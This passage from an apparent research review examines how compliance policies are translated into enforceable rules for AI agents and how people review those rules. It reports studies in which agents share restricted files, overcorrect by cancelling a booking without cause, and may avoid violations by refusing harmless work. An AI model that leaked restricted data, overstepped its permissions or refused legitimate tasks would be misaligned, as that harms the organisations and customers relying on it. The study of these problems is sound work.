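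The earlier study, *Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026), started with 485 access control statements from a research dataset called ACRE. Its system accepted 389 as clear policies, and 371 of the resulting rules compiled. The study's 95.3% compile rate excludes the 96 rejected statements. The system then tested each rule. The rules passed 82.2% of the tests with requests they should allow and 98.9% of the tests with requests they should refuse.

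The 98.9% is weak evidence because a rule that refused everything would pass every refusal test. The other pass rate, 82.2%, depends heavily on how the tests are written. It fell to 62.1% when a simpler program wrote them instead of a language model. The engineers attribute most of these failures to the tests rather than the rules. They may be right, but that would make the pass rate an unreliable measure of the rules.

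Prose2Policy had no baseline for comparison. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) added one in September in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*. They had Claude translate 372 ACRE statements, each with a clear subject, action and resource, in two ways. The baseline was a single prompt asking for a Rego rule. The structured method first split the statement into a decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose. It then checked those parts against a list of permitted terms, wrote the rule, and sent any faults back to the model for correction.

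| Result | Single prompt | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| Statements attempted, of 372 | 77 | 206 |
| Rules that passed every check, of 372 | 15.3% | 50.3% |
| Rules that passed every check, of the 77 statements both attempted | 74.0% | 90.9% |

The single prompt usually produced no rule at all, which was its main problem. The gap between the two methods was much smaller on the statements that both attempted. The structured method still rejected 166 statements, although the dataset's annotators had found a subject, an action and a resource in every one. A rejection is safer than a wrong rule because it is visible, provided that the officer gets the list of rejected statements.

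The most serious security errors don't stop a rule from compiling. Among the 77 shared statements, the engineers counted three kinds:

| What the rule needed | Single prompt | Structured method |
|---|---|---|
| An active refusal | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| A condition on ownership, such as "their own records" | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| A condition on status, such as "pending" | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

The easiest error to understand is a lost ownership condition, where "Patients may view their own records" becomes a rule that lets any patient view anyone's records. A missing refusal is less obvious. The single prompt often produced a file that denies actions by default but has no rule against the forbidden action, so a broader permit could allow it, as in AWS's banking example.

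The structured method scored perfectly on ownership and status because two checks search the original statement for words such as "their own" or "pending" and then look for a matching condition in the rule. The engineers plan similar checks for conditions such as "during business hours" but haven't built them. The scores also come from very few test cases. A compliance officer could still use the idea by listing the words that signal conditions in the organisation's manual and asking for a check on each.

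In this study, a rule counts as correct if it compiles, meets a style standard and passes tests that the system generates from its own interpretation of the statement. If the system misses a condition, the rule and the tests may both omit it, and the rule passes. The system also adds missing facts to a test request so that it meets the rule's conditions, which means a rule with an invented condition could pass too. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge that their measure doesn't establish that a rule matches the policy's intent, and they plan to separate the tests from the translation. Until they do, the officer's own list of expected decisions is a better test because it comes from the policy.

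### When the agent can't see the deciding fact

An organisation could avoid translation by giving the agent the written policy and relying on the agent to comply. This would suit a compliance officer, who could read the same text as the agent. But a policy often depends on facts that the agent doesn't have.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. The folder contains a handbook, a setup guide and a "Team Reference Sheet". The sheet includes pay guidance that only HR and managers may see, but nothing in its name or in the agent's tools shows this. The agent shares all three files.

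The researchers, from the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 risky cases of this kind and 60 similar cases in which the action was allowed. They tested five models with a prompt that told them to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions. In a second test, they added the organisation's general rules to the prompt but still withheld the facts about particular files and people.

| Model | Violations in 60 risky cases | With the general rules in the prompt |
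|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58 | 18 |
| GPT-5 mini | 59 | 19 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 59 | 51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 | 19 |

In the first column, the models had neither the rules nor the facts, so their violations don't measure disobedience. The second column is more relevant to an organisation that puts its policy in the prompt. Violations fell from 286 to 122 across the 300 risky runs, but the size of the drop varied greatly by model. The models still couldn't tell which file was restricted, so they presumably avoided many violations by being cautious in general. Wu and Gong report how often the models broke policy in the 60 harmless cases but not how often they refused a harmless request, so the effect of that caution on legitimate work is unknown.

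The researchers then built a checker, Sentinel, which had access to the hidden facts. It classified 93.0% of the runs correctly, with 5 false alarms and 37 missed violations. A filter that searched only for sensitive words and figures in the visible text classified 68.8% correctly and missed about 60% of the violations.

The result is better evidence that applying a policy correctly requires the right information than that enforceable rules work better than an agent's judgement. Sentinel had facts that the models never received, and the researchers didn't test a model that had both the policy and the facts. A Cedar rule that checked only the file name and the recipient would also have allowed the pay guidance to be shared.

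That information also has to be complete. When the researchers randomly deleted 10% of the people and documents from Sentinel's records, it caught an average of 87% of the violations it had caught with full records. With half deleted, it caught 52%. For each sentence in a policy, a compliance officer should therefore ask which system holds the information needed to apply it, who keeps that information up to date, and whether the policy engine receives it.

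### When the written policy is wrong

An agent with all the facts can still go wrong if the written policy doesn't match what the organisation wants. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyBank*, test whether an agent can learn the intended policy from feedback. They use a benchmark called τ-bench, in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. They found three kinds of gap:

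| Kind of gap | What the written policy says | What the benchmark expects |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Insurance gives a full refund for cancellations due to health or weather | Other unforeseen reasons count too |
| Missing exception | Customers may exchange an item for a different option of the same product | A customer with a defective item may have an identical replacement |
| False dependency | The agent may compensate a customer who complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel | The customer doesn't have to want a change |

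After each task, a developer gives feedback on what the agent should have done. A second language model compares this with what the agent did and revises a set of notes, which state when each tool may be used and under what conditions. The agent consults the notes in later tasks. The researchers tested it on new versions of the tasks that had exposed a gap, 21 for the airline and 9 for the shop:

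| | Airline, Gemini 3 Pro | Airline, Claude Opus 4.5 | Shop, Gemini 3 Pro | Shop, Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 1% | 30% | 31% | 47% |
| With PolicyBank | 74% | 72% | 83% | 78% |
| With PolicyBank, right in all four attempts | 48% | 40% | 55% | 67% |

The feedback has to include an explanation. With only pass-or-fail feedback, Gemini got 31% of the airline tasks right, compared with 90% when a person wrote a clarification. The notes can also make the agent overcorrect. After feedback on the insurance rule, the agent accepted more reasons for cancelling and cancelled a booking for a customer who had simply chosen not to travel. It needed another round of feedback to tell the two situations apart.

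The "intended" policy behind these scores comes from places where τ-bench's answer key contradicts its own written policy. Other researchers treat these contradictions as mistakes in the key and correct them. Gemini's 1% may therefore mean that it followed the written policy almost every time, which is what many compliance officers would want. An airline could have good reasons to refund only for health and weather.

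PolicyBank also lets the agent's policy drift from the one the officer approved. Its feedback comes from a developer or tester, and nobody has to edit the written policy. It would be safer to treat each new note as a proposed amendment. The notes are in structured English, so the officer could read them, decide whether the developer or the manual was right, and make any needed change to the manual before the agent's behaviour changes.

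Both studies date from April 2026, and stronger models have come out since. Newer models will probably misread fewer sentences and handle complicated tasks better, but they still can't detect that a file is restricted if no tool reports it, or that an airline meant something other than what it wrote.

### Where the test policies come from

None of these benchmarks uses a compliance manual from a working organisation. All 714 NGAC-IR sentences come from requirements documents, which describe what software should do, and 585 (82%) concern a single health-record application called iTrust. The larger set of iTrust sentences comes from the ACRE dataset, which the Rego studies also used, so the results from the three translation systems are not fully independent.

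*AutoCedar* explains that existing collections of policy sentences come with no reference rules in Cedar. The researchers designed policy outlines by hand, expanded them with a language model and then had a model write the English requirements. English that a model writes from a finished specification is likely to be more complete and consistent than a manual that several departments have amended over ten years.

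Two other studies use policies closer to those of real agents. *ActPlane* (2026) reports that an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 policies for AI agents into operating system rules, at about three cents each. Every rule compiled, and only two policies needed a second attempt. The model is newer and the set of policies larger than in the Rego studies, but the test measured whether the rules compiled, which the Text2NGAC results show is the easy part of translation.

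The other study, *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), expresses the τ-bench policies as formal rules. The airline policy alone took several dozen rules. The booking rule requires the customer to have confirmed, but a confirmation from any earlier point in the conversation is enough, even if it was for a different reservation. The agent could therefore book one flight after the customer had agreed to another. An officer who knew the business would probably question that rule if somebody described it in plain English.

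As far as the papers report, no compliance staff judged the results. The NGAC-IR researchers marked the output themselves, annotators reviewed the Atlassian cases, and automated tests scored the Rego rules. The lack of compliance staff matters most for sentences with two reasonable readings, because a researcher can choose either reading and mark a rule as faithful, while a compliance officer may know that the regulator accepts only one.

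### What the error rate means for a 200-sentence manual

Suppose an organisation runs NGAC-IR on a manual of 200 policy sentences and gets the same results as in the test. The number of sentences with errors would be:

200 × 31/714 ≈ 8.7, or about nine

The checks would send about 21 sentences to a person. Roughly seven of those would contain errors, seven would have minor problems and seven would be correct. If the reviewer caught every flagged error, which the experiments in the next section give reason to doubt, the number left would be:

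200 × 5/714 ≈ 1.4, or one or two

If errors occur independently, the chance that at least one unflagged error remains is about 75%. About 30 other sentences would have unflagged minor problems, including some names that are too general. The estimate of one or two unflagged errors is rough because it is based on only five missed errors in the test. A real manual could well have more, since its sentences are likely to be longer and to contain amounts, which the template can't record.

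An officer could compare all 200 sentences with their templates in a day or two, which would be worth doing for an agent that moves money. An officer with less time should start with the conditions, because they account for three of the five errors that the checks missed. Without knowing the rule language, the officer can search the manual for words such as "only", "until", "unless" and "after" and check that each has an entry in the template's condition field.

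## Experiments with people who write, read and review rules

The estimate of one or two errors left in a 200-sentence manual assumed that a reviewer would correct every error the software flagged. Researchers have tested people on similar work for more than twenty years, asking office workers to write privacy rules, students to remove excessive permissions, and programmers to turn a traffic law into code. Most of these experiments predate AI agents and few involved compliance staff, but the tasks resemble those in a sign-off.

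People generally decided more accurately when a tool did part of the reasoning for them, for example by pointing out an empty field or working out the combined effect of several rules. Tools that only coloured, rearranged or pre-filled the same information made the work faster or more pleasant but had little effect on accuracy. This is a working hypothesis, since it is based on a handful of studies with different tasks and participants.

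### Writing privacy rules with SPARCLE

SPARCLE was a research tool from IBM for people who write an organisation's privacy rules and don't program. As Brodie, Karat and Karat (2005), in *Designing a Privacy Management Tool*, describe it, a user could either type rules in ordinary English or pick the parts of each rule from lists. The tool kept the two versions in step, and IBM intended it to turn them into a machine-readable policy. Each rule had four compulsory parts and two optional ones:

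| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| User | Billing staff |
| Action | May use |
| Data | A customer's address |
| Purpose | To send invoices |
| Condition (optional) | If the customer has an open account |
| Obligation (optional) | Delete the address after a year |

The researchers tested the two methods on 36 employees of a large IT company who had never worked on privacy policies. Each person did three tasks, set in health care, government and banking, and each task called for five or six rules. Everyone wrote the first set with no help. They then wrote one set in English with a template that showed the parts of a rule, and one set by choosing from lists. Half used the template first and half used the lists first.

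Each correct part earned one point, so a task with five rules, one condition and one obligation was worth 5 × 4 + 1 + 1 = 22 points.

| Method | Parts correct | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| English with no help | 42% | 15 min 10 s |
| English with a template | 75% | 13 min 34 s |
| Choosing from lists | 80% | 16 min 32 s |

The difference between the template and the lists could be chance, although people were reliably faster with the template. Some of the improvement over unaided writing may come from practice, because everyone did the unaided task first. Brodie and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the methods, which seems fair because one practice round without feedback is unlikely to nearly double a score. A compliance team doesn't need to buy software to copy the template. It can rewrite each sentence of its manual under fixed headings before an engineer sees it.

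Even with help, people got four to six of the 22 parts wrong or left them out. Conditions were the only kind of part that neither method significantly improved. Each task contained only one condition, so the test could easily have missed a modest gain, but each task also contained only one obligation, and both methods improved those. The NGAC-IR system's automated checks were also worst at finding dropped conditions, so neither a template nor a language model removes the need to search the manual for "only" and "unless".

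The experiment measured whether people included everything from a description in the rules they wrote. This is similar to measuring whether they notice a missing rule, except that only part of a rule is missing. Participants did not predict decisions or review other people's rules.

Brodie and colleagues also showed SPARCLE to 22 people who created, implemented or audited privacy policies in health care, banking and government. Of the participants in the older studies, these were the closest to compliance officers. They rated the two versions of the tool 5.39 and 5.55 out of 7, but the ratings are weak evidence that it would have helped them, since nobody scored their work. According to *Usable Privacy and Security For Personal Information Management*, the 2004 prototypes looked real but had no working code behind them.

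The professionals also wanted to paste in an existing policy to find its gaps, a use the designers hadn't planned. If a rule let a group of staff use some data but gave no purpose, SPARCLE would show "none found" in the purpose field, which an officer can spot without understanding any code. However, a form can only expose a gap if it has a field for the missing information. SPARCLE had no field for how often something may happen, so the retailer's "once per order" could have disappeared without leaving a blank.

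### Usability problems and coloured text

By 2007, further tests with SPARCLE had turned up five problems for people who write rules. All five could occur in the retailer's refund policy:

| Problem | How it could arise with refunds |
|---|---|
| Grouping objects | The policy covers "all payment tools", but the rules name each tool separately, so a new tool has no rule |
| Using terms consistently | One clause says "customer", another "account holder", and nobody knows if they are the same person |
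| Making defaults clear | A reader can't tell if the engine allows or refuses a refund that no rule mentions |
| Conveying the structure of a rule | The writer leaves out who may make the refund, or puts two rules in one sentence |
| Preventing conflicts | One rule allows refunds up to $1,000 and another blocks them above $500 |

Cedar settles defaults and conflicts in a fixed way, but a reviewer who has forgotten how will still predict the wrong decision. Reviewers who read a rule file only twice a year most need a reminder about default deny, so every file they receive should begin with one.

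Validation catches only some inconsistent terms. Grouping remains a problem, especially for agents, because engineers keep adding tools. Under default deny, an ungrouped tool doesn't work until somebody writes a permit rule for it. A forbid rule that lists tools by name is more dangerous, since it won't cover new tools.

One simple remedy is to colour the text so that each part of a rule stands out, as programmers' editors do. Vaniea, Karat and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Assistance of Natural Language Policy Authoring*, added this to an editor for rules written in English. Participants read descriptions of changes in an organisation and wrote rules to match. They liked the new interface, but their rules were no more accurate.

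The researchers argue that people go through three phases when they write or modify a policy and that the colouring did not support this process. Given the result, trials of a new policy viewer should count wrong decisions as well as ask for opinions, because an officer may find the viewer much clearer and still make the same number of mistakes.

### Showing what several rules do together

Predicting a decision gets harder as rules accumulate, because the decision depends on all of them. SPARCLE's designers added a table to help. It listed groups of staff along the top and kinds of data down the side, and each cell contained the purposes, conditions and obligations that applied. Someone could see at a glance which staff never had access to a given kind of data. Privacy professionals rated the table highly, though Brodie and colleagues weren't sure how well it would work for a policy with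 hundreds of rules.

In 2008, Robert Reeder and colleagues tested the Expandable Grid, an interface for file permissions in Windows XP. The grid is a table of people and files in which each cell shows whether a person can use a file after the software has combined all the rules. The standard Windows interface listed the rules and left users to combine them. In a test with 36 people, participants did far better with the grid than with the standard interface on a broad range of permission-setting tasks.

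The same idea works for refunds. Take the earlier pair of permits, for refunds under $500 by refund-agent and under $1,000 by any caller. A list shows a $500 limit in the first rule, and a hurried reader may stop there. A grid shows the decisions:

| Caller | $499 | $500 | $999 | $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| refund-agent | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| returns-clerk | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |

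The $500 limit has no effect, and the officer can see this without knowing how permits combine. The gains that Vatsa and colleagues measured more recently with PolicySummarizer also support the approach.

Both studies used policies about who can access which files or data. An agent's rules also depend on amounts, stated reasons and earlier calls, which don't fit easily into rows and columns. Somebody has to choose the amounts along the top, and a grid with columns for $100 and $2,000 would have hidden the problem. A grid also has no column for a second refund on the same order unless somebody thinks to add one. So a grid helps a reviewer predict what the rules will do, but does little to help them notice a missing rule.

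### AuthzMap and the review of existing permissions

Large organisations regularly ask managers to go through their staff's permissions and cancel any that are no longer needed. This process, called an access review, resembles the periodic re-approval of an agent's rules, though the list of permissions is usually much longer.

Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014), in *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, interviewed security practitioners about access reviews. The main difficulties were scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues (2024), in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews*, explain how some of these arise. When a permission has an uninformative name, a manager who doesn't know what it does tends to guess and leave it in place. Managers also don't see reviews as their real job. A sensible permission can look wrong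 in exceptional cases, such as when an employee is covering for a colleague on leave.

The interviews were part of a larger project. *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, Jaferian's doctoral thesis from the same year, describes a field study of 19 security practitioners and a survey of 49. The researchers analysed the work with activity theory, which studies how people use tools to reach a goal in a particular social setting. They concluded that a reviewer needs to know about the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of the policy. A list of names and permissions leaves out most of this.

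They designed AuthzMap, a new interface for access reviews, from this analysis and compared it with two commercial systems. The thesis reports 430 participants and the conference paper 340. Across seven tasks, the results were:

| Measure | Better with AuthzMap | Worse with AuthzMap |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 5 of 7 tasks | None reported |
| Accuracy | 1 of 7 tasks | 1 of 7 tasks |

The thesis's abstract mentions only the gain in accuracy, while the conference paper's also mentions the loss. Together, the gain and the loss give no reason to expect better decisions overall. Participants did the same work more efficiently, which is valuable to an organisation with 100,000 permissions to check. For a compliance officer who signs off a dozen refund rules twice a year, accuracy matters more than speed, because an extra hour of review matters little but a mistake could last for six months.

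AuthzMap gives reviewers better access to the facts and leaves the judgement to them, whereas the Expandable Grid and PolicySummarizer compute an answer that people often get wrong when they work it out themselves. This may explain why the accuracy results differ so much, though the tasks differed too. The analysis behind AuthzMap is still useful for agents, where the corresponding facts would be the agent's purpose, the tools it can call, the staff or customers who can start it, and every change since the last approval. These facts help an officer decide whether the agent needs a permission, but they don't show what a complicated rule permits.

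### How preselected answers affect a review

Baumer and colleagues tested a much simpler change to the interface. They gave 102 students, mostly in business informatics and IT security, a one-page description of an imaginary marketing department and the jobs of its three teams. Each student then chose whether to keep or revoke each of 160 permissions. The description justified 80 of them, and the rest were excessive. The software had preselected "keep" for every permission for one group, "revoke" for another, and nothing for a third.

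| Preselected answer | Permissions revoked (80 would be correct) | Share of the kept permissions that were excessive | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 21.0% | 26 min |
| Keep | 66.1 | 20.8% | 19 min |
| Revoke | 77.2 | 22.9% | 21 min |

The differences in quality could be due to chance. Students who started with "revoke" preselected cancelled more permissions, but many of the extra ones they cancelled were permissions people needed for their jobs. The preselected answers mainly saved time and made the work less stressful. An organisation that adds an "approve all" button to its review screen should likewise expect faster, less stressful reviews without a clear gain in quality, and its reports won't show the faster reviews as a problem.

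In the whole experiment, students left roughly 20 of the 80 excessive permissions in place, even though they had all the information they needed on one page and didn't have to read formal language or risk offending a colleague. They spent about eight seconds on each permission. Students who took longer did no better on average, though the six who finished within six minutes did noticeably worse. Half the permissions were excessive, a far higher share than experts expect in a real organisation, where a reviewer would have to stay alert through many more correct entries between mistakes.

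This result affects the previous section's estimates because it suggests that a reviewer won't catch every flagged error. The students' miss rate doesn't apply directly, since a policy sentence with a warning attached gets more attention than line 97 of a list. But if an officer missed a quarter of the roughly seven flagged errors in the 200-sentence manual, nearly two more errors would remain, and the likely total would rise from one or two to about three.

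The students could only revoke permissions that somebody had granted. They never saw missing ones, so the experiment can't show whether people notice an absent rule. Most access reviews have the same limitation, because they start from a list of existing permissions and not from the written policy.

### Fifty-two programs for one speed limit

The experiments so far involve people who write or check rules in a form designed for them. An engineer who translates a manual into Cedar has to make more choices, and even a very simple law allows many such choices.

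In 2013, Greg Conti, Woodrow Hartzog, Lisa Shay and John Nelson presented an experiment at the We Robot conference in which they asked 52 programmers to write software that issues speeding tickets. *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (Ars Technica, 2013) reported that the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy. They had two weeks, and all of them received the same two datasets, one of the speeds that a Toyota Prius recorded on a commute and one of the speed limits along the road.

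The researchers divided the programmers into three groups. They asked the first to implement the letter of the law and the second to implement its intent. They gave the third a detailed specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had reviewed, and explained it in person.

In the experiment, programmers with no legal training worked separately on programs that issued tickets based on sensor readings. *Strict-ish liability?*, a post on the University of Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every reading above the limit. Some programmers who had followed the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would.

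Much of the difference arose because the law doesn't define when one offence ends and another begins. If a sensor takes one reading per second and a car stays above the limit for five minutes, a program could issue 300 tickets or a single one. A police officer with a speed gun never has to make this choice. Programmers also had to decide whether to allow a margin. The car sometimes exceeded the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no margin would fine a driver who was trying to obey.

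The retailer's "once per order" has the same difficulty. If a customer returns two faulty lamps from one order a week apart, two engineers could reasonably disagree about whether the second lamp breaks the rule. An employee would probably use common sense or ask, but the engine will apply the engineer's reading to every customer.

The students in the experiment had no client to ask, whereas an engineer in a company can ask the compliance department. But the engineer first has to realise that there is something to ask. Each program presumably seemed a natural reading of the law to the student who wrote it, and a compliance officer who saw only that program would have no reason to suspect that 51 others gave different results.

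The researchers recommend writing a specification for the software and testing it rigorously. An organisation could also make use of the disagreement by having two engineers write the rules for its riskiest clauses separately and comparing the two versions with a tool such as Cedar's. Where the versions differ on a call, the organisation can ask the compliance officer a question they can answer, such as "Should this customer get the second refund?" This would find ambiguities before launch without requiring the officer to read either version, but it takes a second engineer's time and won't reveal a misreading that both engineers share.

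### Lawyers and programmers in one team

In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested whether adding a legal expert to a programming team would help prevent misreadings of the law. Of the 15 teams, nine consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a legal expert. The computer scientists were advanced students with web programming experience, and the legal experts were law students in their later years.

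Each team turned an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code into a tool that would tell members of the public how the law applied to the circumstances they described. The researchers deliberately chose an excerpt with some clear-cut parts and some that call for judgement. They recorded more than 100 hours of screen activity and conversation.

Even the teams with a legal expert mostly produced tools that gave incorrect legal advice, and their tools made the law seem stricter than it is. Participants didn't recognise these errors, and the computer scientists in particular were more confident in their tools than the results justified. Escher and colleagues trace many of the problems to differences in how lawyers and computer scientists reason. The teams had no good method for combining the two approaches, so including a legal expert didn't get the legal knowledge into the software.

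This result counts against pairing a compliance officer with an engineer, which the regulatory texts on the whole support. Six mixed teams of students are too few to show how often such pairs fail, and a company's engineer and officer may have worked together for years. The teams were also building software from scratch, whereas in the pairing proposed for sign-off, the officer and an independent engineer would check finished rules. But the study shows that an organisation can't treat the lawyer's presence as evidence that the rules are right. The pair needs something specific to check together, such as a list of requests for which the officer has already written down the correct decisions.

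Escher's participants and Baumer's also differed in how well they judged their own work. In the access review, students' ratings of their performance correlated fairly strongly with their actual accuracy (0.61, where 1 is perfect). They could find the answer to every case in that document, so a student who was guessing probably knew it. The programmers didn't know the law well enough to see what they had missed. An officer reading Cedar for the first time is in the programmers' position, so the organisation can learn very little from hearing that the officer is "fairly comfortable with it".

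### Reading code and certifying it

Signing off on a rule requires more than understanding it, and one small study asked about the two separately. Catala is a programming language for turning legislation into software. The paper *Catala* reports that researchers showed code to French participants with legal training and asked them five questions. One was whether they could read the code "without getting a headache", and later ones were whether they understood it and could link it to the law. The last was whether they could certify that the code does "exactly what the law says and nothing more".

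*Catala* (2021) reports that many participants answered no to that last question in the second round. The code implemented part of the US tax code, and the researchers think the French participants hesitated because they didn't know American tax law. Based on conversations with lawyers closer to the project, the researchers believe that people who know the law and have basic training in Catala could reach that level of confidence, but the study didn't test this.

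The participants were arguably right to refuse, because someone who can follow every line still can't vouch for a match with a law they don't know. A compliance officer who knows the law but can't read the rules has the opposite problem. A sign-off form could borrow the wording of the last question. "Exactly what the law says" covers missing rules and conditions, while "nothing more" covers permissions that the policy never granted. Having officers answer the two parts separately, with "I can't tell" as an option, will give the organisation more information than a yes or no.

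### Agent permissions and AI-written rules, 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have started to look at people and AI agents together, but mostly at people who use an agent themselves. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviews 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions and compares them with five commercial agents. It reports large gaps in usability, transparency and user control. The paper distinguishes systems with user-set permissions from those that apply the same policy to every user, which are closer to what the retailer's compliance officer has to approve.

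In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised a simulated assistant that took 18 actions over a day of email, appointments and travel. One group approved or denied each action, another let the assistant decide when to ask, and a third set standing rules beforehand. The third approach is closest to writing an enforceable rule. But these participants wrote rules for their own assistant and knew what they wanted, whereas a compliance officer has to judge rules that an engineer or a model wrote for thousands of customers.

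*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used imaginary situations to study how people decide which data an assistant may use. The researchers first asked participants about their privacy concerns, and they cite earlier evidence that such questions make people more cautious. The participants' decisions may therefore overstate how careful people usually are.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) draws on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, who had more technical knowledge. Even they often understood agents mainly through the actions they could see. How closely they watched an agent depended on the risk, but also on trust, time and tiredness. They cared whether an action matched what they had asked for, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. A reader normally can't learn any of these three things from a permission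 rule. An officer could ask for a note beside each permit on whether the organisation can reverse the action, since a mistaken refund is easier to recover from than a deleted customer record.

Two projects come closer to compliance work. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* had participants, including legal experts, contribute to policy files for generative AI, and an approver then reviewed the files. Participants found it intuitive to contribute, and some identified and fixed conflicts between policies. The approver's comments improved some policies, and others went through unchanged.

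However, participants largely overlooked the part of each file that recorded the policy's version and specified what the software should do after a violation. These omissions are serious in a sign-off because without the version number, nobody can later tell which text the approver approved, and a policy that correctly identifies a violation may have little effect if the response is wrong. The team used the files to generate training data for a language model, not to control tool calls, and it reports no count of the errors that the approver caught or missed.

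The other project, LANTERN, works out access rules from an organisation's logs and has a language model summarise them for business staff. *Generation of Human Comprehensible Access Control Policies from Audit Logs* (2026) reports a test of the summaries on five policies with 3 to 29 rules, in which a second language model judged their accuracy. The summary of the smallest policy scored only 90% because the model had merged two overlapping rules. Merging such rules is risky because one permit can undo another's limit where they overlap. Readers need accurate summaries to understand the rules, but no business staff took part in this test, so it doesn't show whether they would understand them.

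None of these studies tested whether compliance staff could find errors in an agent's enforceable rules. The professionals who saw SPARCLE rated a prototype, and Granite's approver reviewed a different kind of policy. The best accuracy figures come from engineers and students.

### A test with compliance officers

An organisation or a university could fill this gap with a modest experiment. Each officer would receive a short refund policy and a set of rules with planted faults. Half of them would see the code with an English summary, and half would see a review sheet with decisions at the boundaries, like the one proposed earlier for automated checks. The researchers would score each ability separately:

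| Ability | Task | What a correct answer would include |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the words | Explain what `amount < 500` does | A refund of exactly $500 doesn't meet the condition |
| Predicting decisions | Decide ten calls under two permits and a forbid | The broader permit lets some refunds past the lower limit, but not past the forbid |
| Noticing a missing rule | Compare the rules with the written policy | Nothing limits an order to one refund |
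| Knowing what isn't enforced | Mark the sentences that the engine can't check | The engine doesn't know whether the goods are faulty |

Suppose 40% of officers would find the missing rule with the English summary and 70% with the review sheet. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need this many people in each group:

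n ≈ [(1.96 × √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45) + 0.84 × √(0.4 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3)) / 0.3]² ≈ 42

The 0.55 is the average of the two success rates, 0.45 is the matching failure rate, and 0.3 is the difference the researchers hope to detect. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The 84 officers are fewer than the students in Baumer's experiment, though officers are harder to recruit.

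Some of the rule sets should contain no faults. Otherwise an officer who objected to everything would get a perfect score, even though in a real company that officer's objections would soon stop having any effect.

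## Interviews and surveys on how organisations review permissions

An experiment with 84 compliance officers could show whether they find a fault in permission rules when they are given the rules and time to read them. At work, an officer may never receive the rules, or may receive them while a product launch is waiting for the answer. Interviews and surveys are the main evidence on these working conditions. The most detailed interviews predate today's agents by more than ten years, and the recent surveys cover which firms use agents more than how firms approve them.

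### Policy makers and implementers

*Real Life Challenges in Access-control Management* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2009) reports on interviews with 13 people who managed access at two universities and three non-profit organisations. Most managed doors with swipe cards and keys, and a few managed shared files. The researchers found that the work involved two jobs, usually done by different people. Policy makers decide who should have access and know the reasons, but they generally can't see the settings. Implementers can see and change the settings but often don't know what they should be. With an AI agent, the compliance officer is usually the policy maker and the engineer is the implementer.

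Implementers often weren't told about changes. Six described staff changes that should have altered someone's access but that they hadn't heard about. Policy makers also couldn't see what the implementers had done. Everyone in the study remembered either asking for a report on the current settings or having to produce one.

Once or twice a year, two administrators, whom the researchers call Beth and Sara, checked the list of people who could open each door. Occasionally they found someone who shouldn't have been on it, which Sara put down to a slip of the finger. They wanted to check more often. They regularly received the lists, which an implementer called David sent out every month, but still read them only once or twice a year. An organisation that emails an agent's rules to its compliance team every month should therefore record when somebody reads them, because sending the emails doesn't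 ensure a monthly review.

The reasons for a setting were easy to lose as well. A network administrator called Ralf said that his memory was the most complete documentation his organisation had. David refused to put exceptions into his system, so the security guards kept a separate list of people they could let into certain rooms. Anyone who reviewed only the system's list would have missed those people. Someone reviewing an agent's refund rules could likewise miss awkward cases if staff handle them on another screen, outside those rules.

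Most implementers kept a record of who had requested each change, usually the email, in case somebody later blamed them. The email is evidence that someone asked for a change, but it doesn't show that the new setting matches the request. A sign-off of "approved, thanks" doesn't show that either.

Bauer and colleagues suggest that software should require a reason before it accepts a change. They also suggest letting policy makers edit their own part of the rules and letting implementers preview the result. That arrangement would work well for a single number, such as the retailer's $500 limit, but much less well for a rule with several conditions.

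The study had only thirteen participants, recruited through existing contacts, so it can't show how common any of this is. None of them worked for a profit-making company. The division is probably worse for agents, though. Beth and Sara could spot a wrong name on a list because they knew their colleagues, but many compliance officers can't read a Cedar policy file.

### Why staff bypass a rule, or get it widened

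A larger study, *Broadening the Scope of Security Usability from the Individual to the Organizational* (Bartsch, 2012), analysed interviews with 118 staff and managers at a profit-making European multinational, including people whom the rules restrict. *How Users Bypass Access Control* (Bartsch and Sasse, 2012) presented the same study at a conference. The interviews lasted about 45 minutes and covered security policy in general, yet 75 of the 118 people raised problems with permissions.

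Bartsch counted 58 mentions of people getting round the restrictions. Of these, 21 involved sharing passwords and 12 involved sending a document by email or on a disc instead of changing who could open it. These people generally described a company that followed its rules, and they felt uneasy about breaking them.

People broke access rules because the official route was slow. Interviewees complained about the effort of requesting a change (15 mentions), the wait (14) and procedures that were unclear or didn't work (13). One explained that someone who needs immediate access for a critical job will use a colleague's password until their own comes through. Borrowing a password takes a minute, and the company bears most of the risk.

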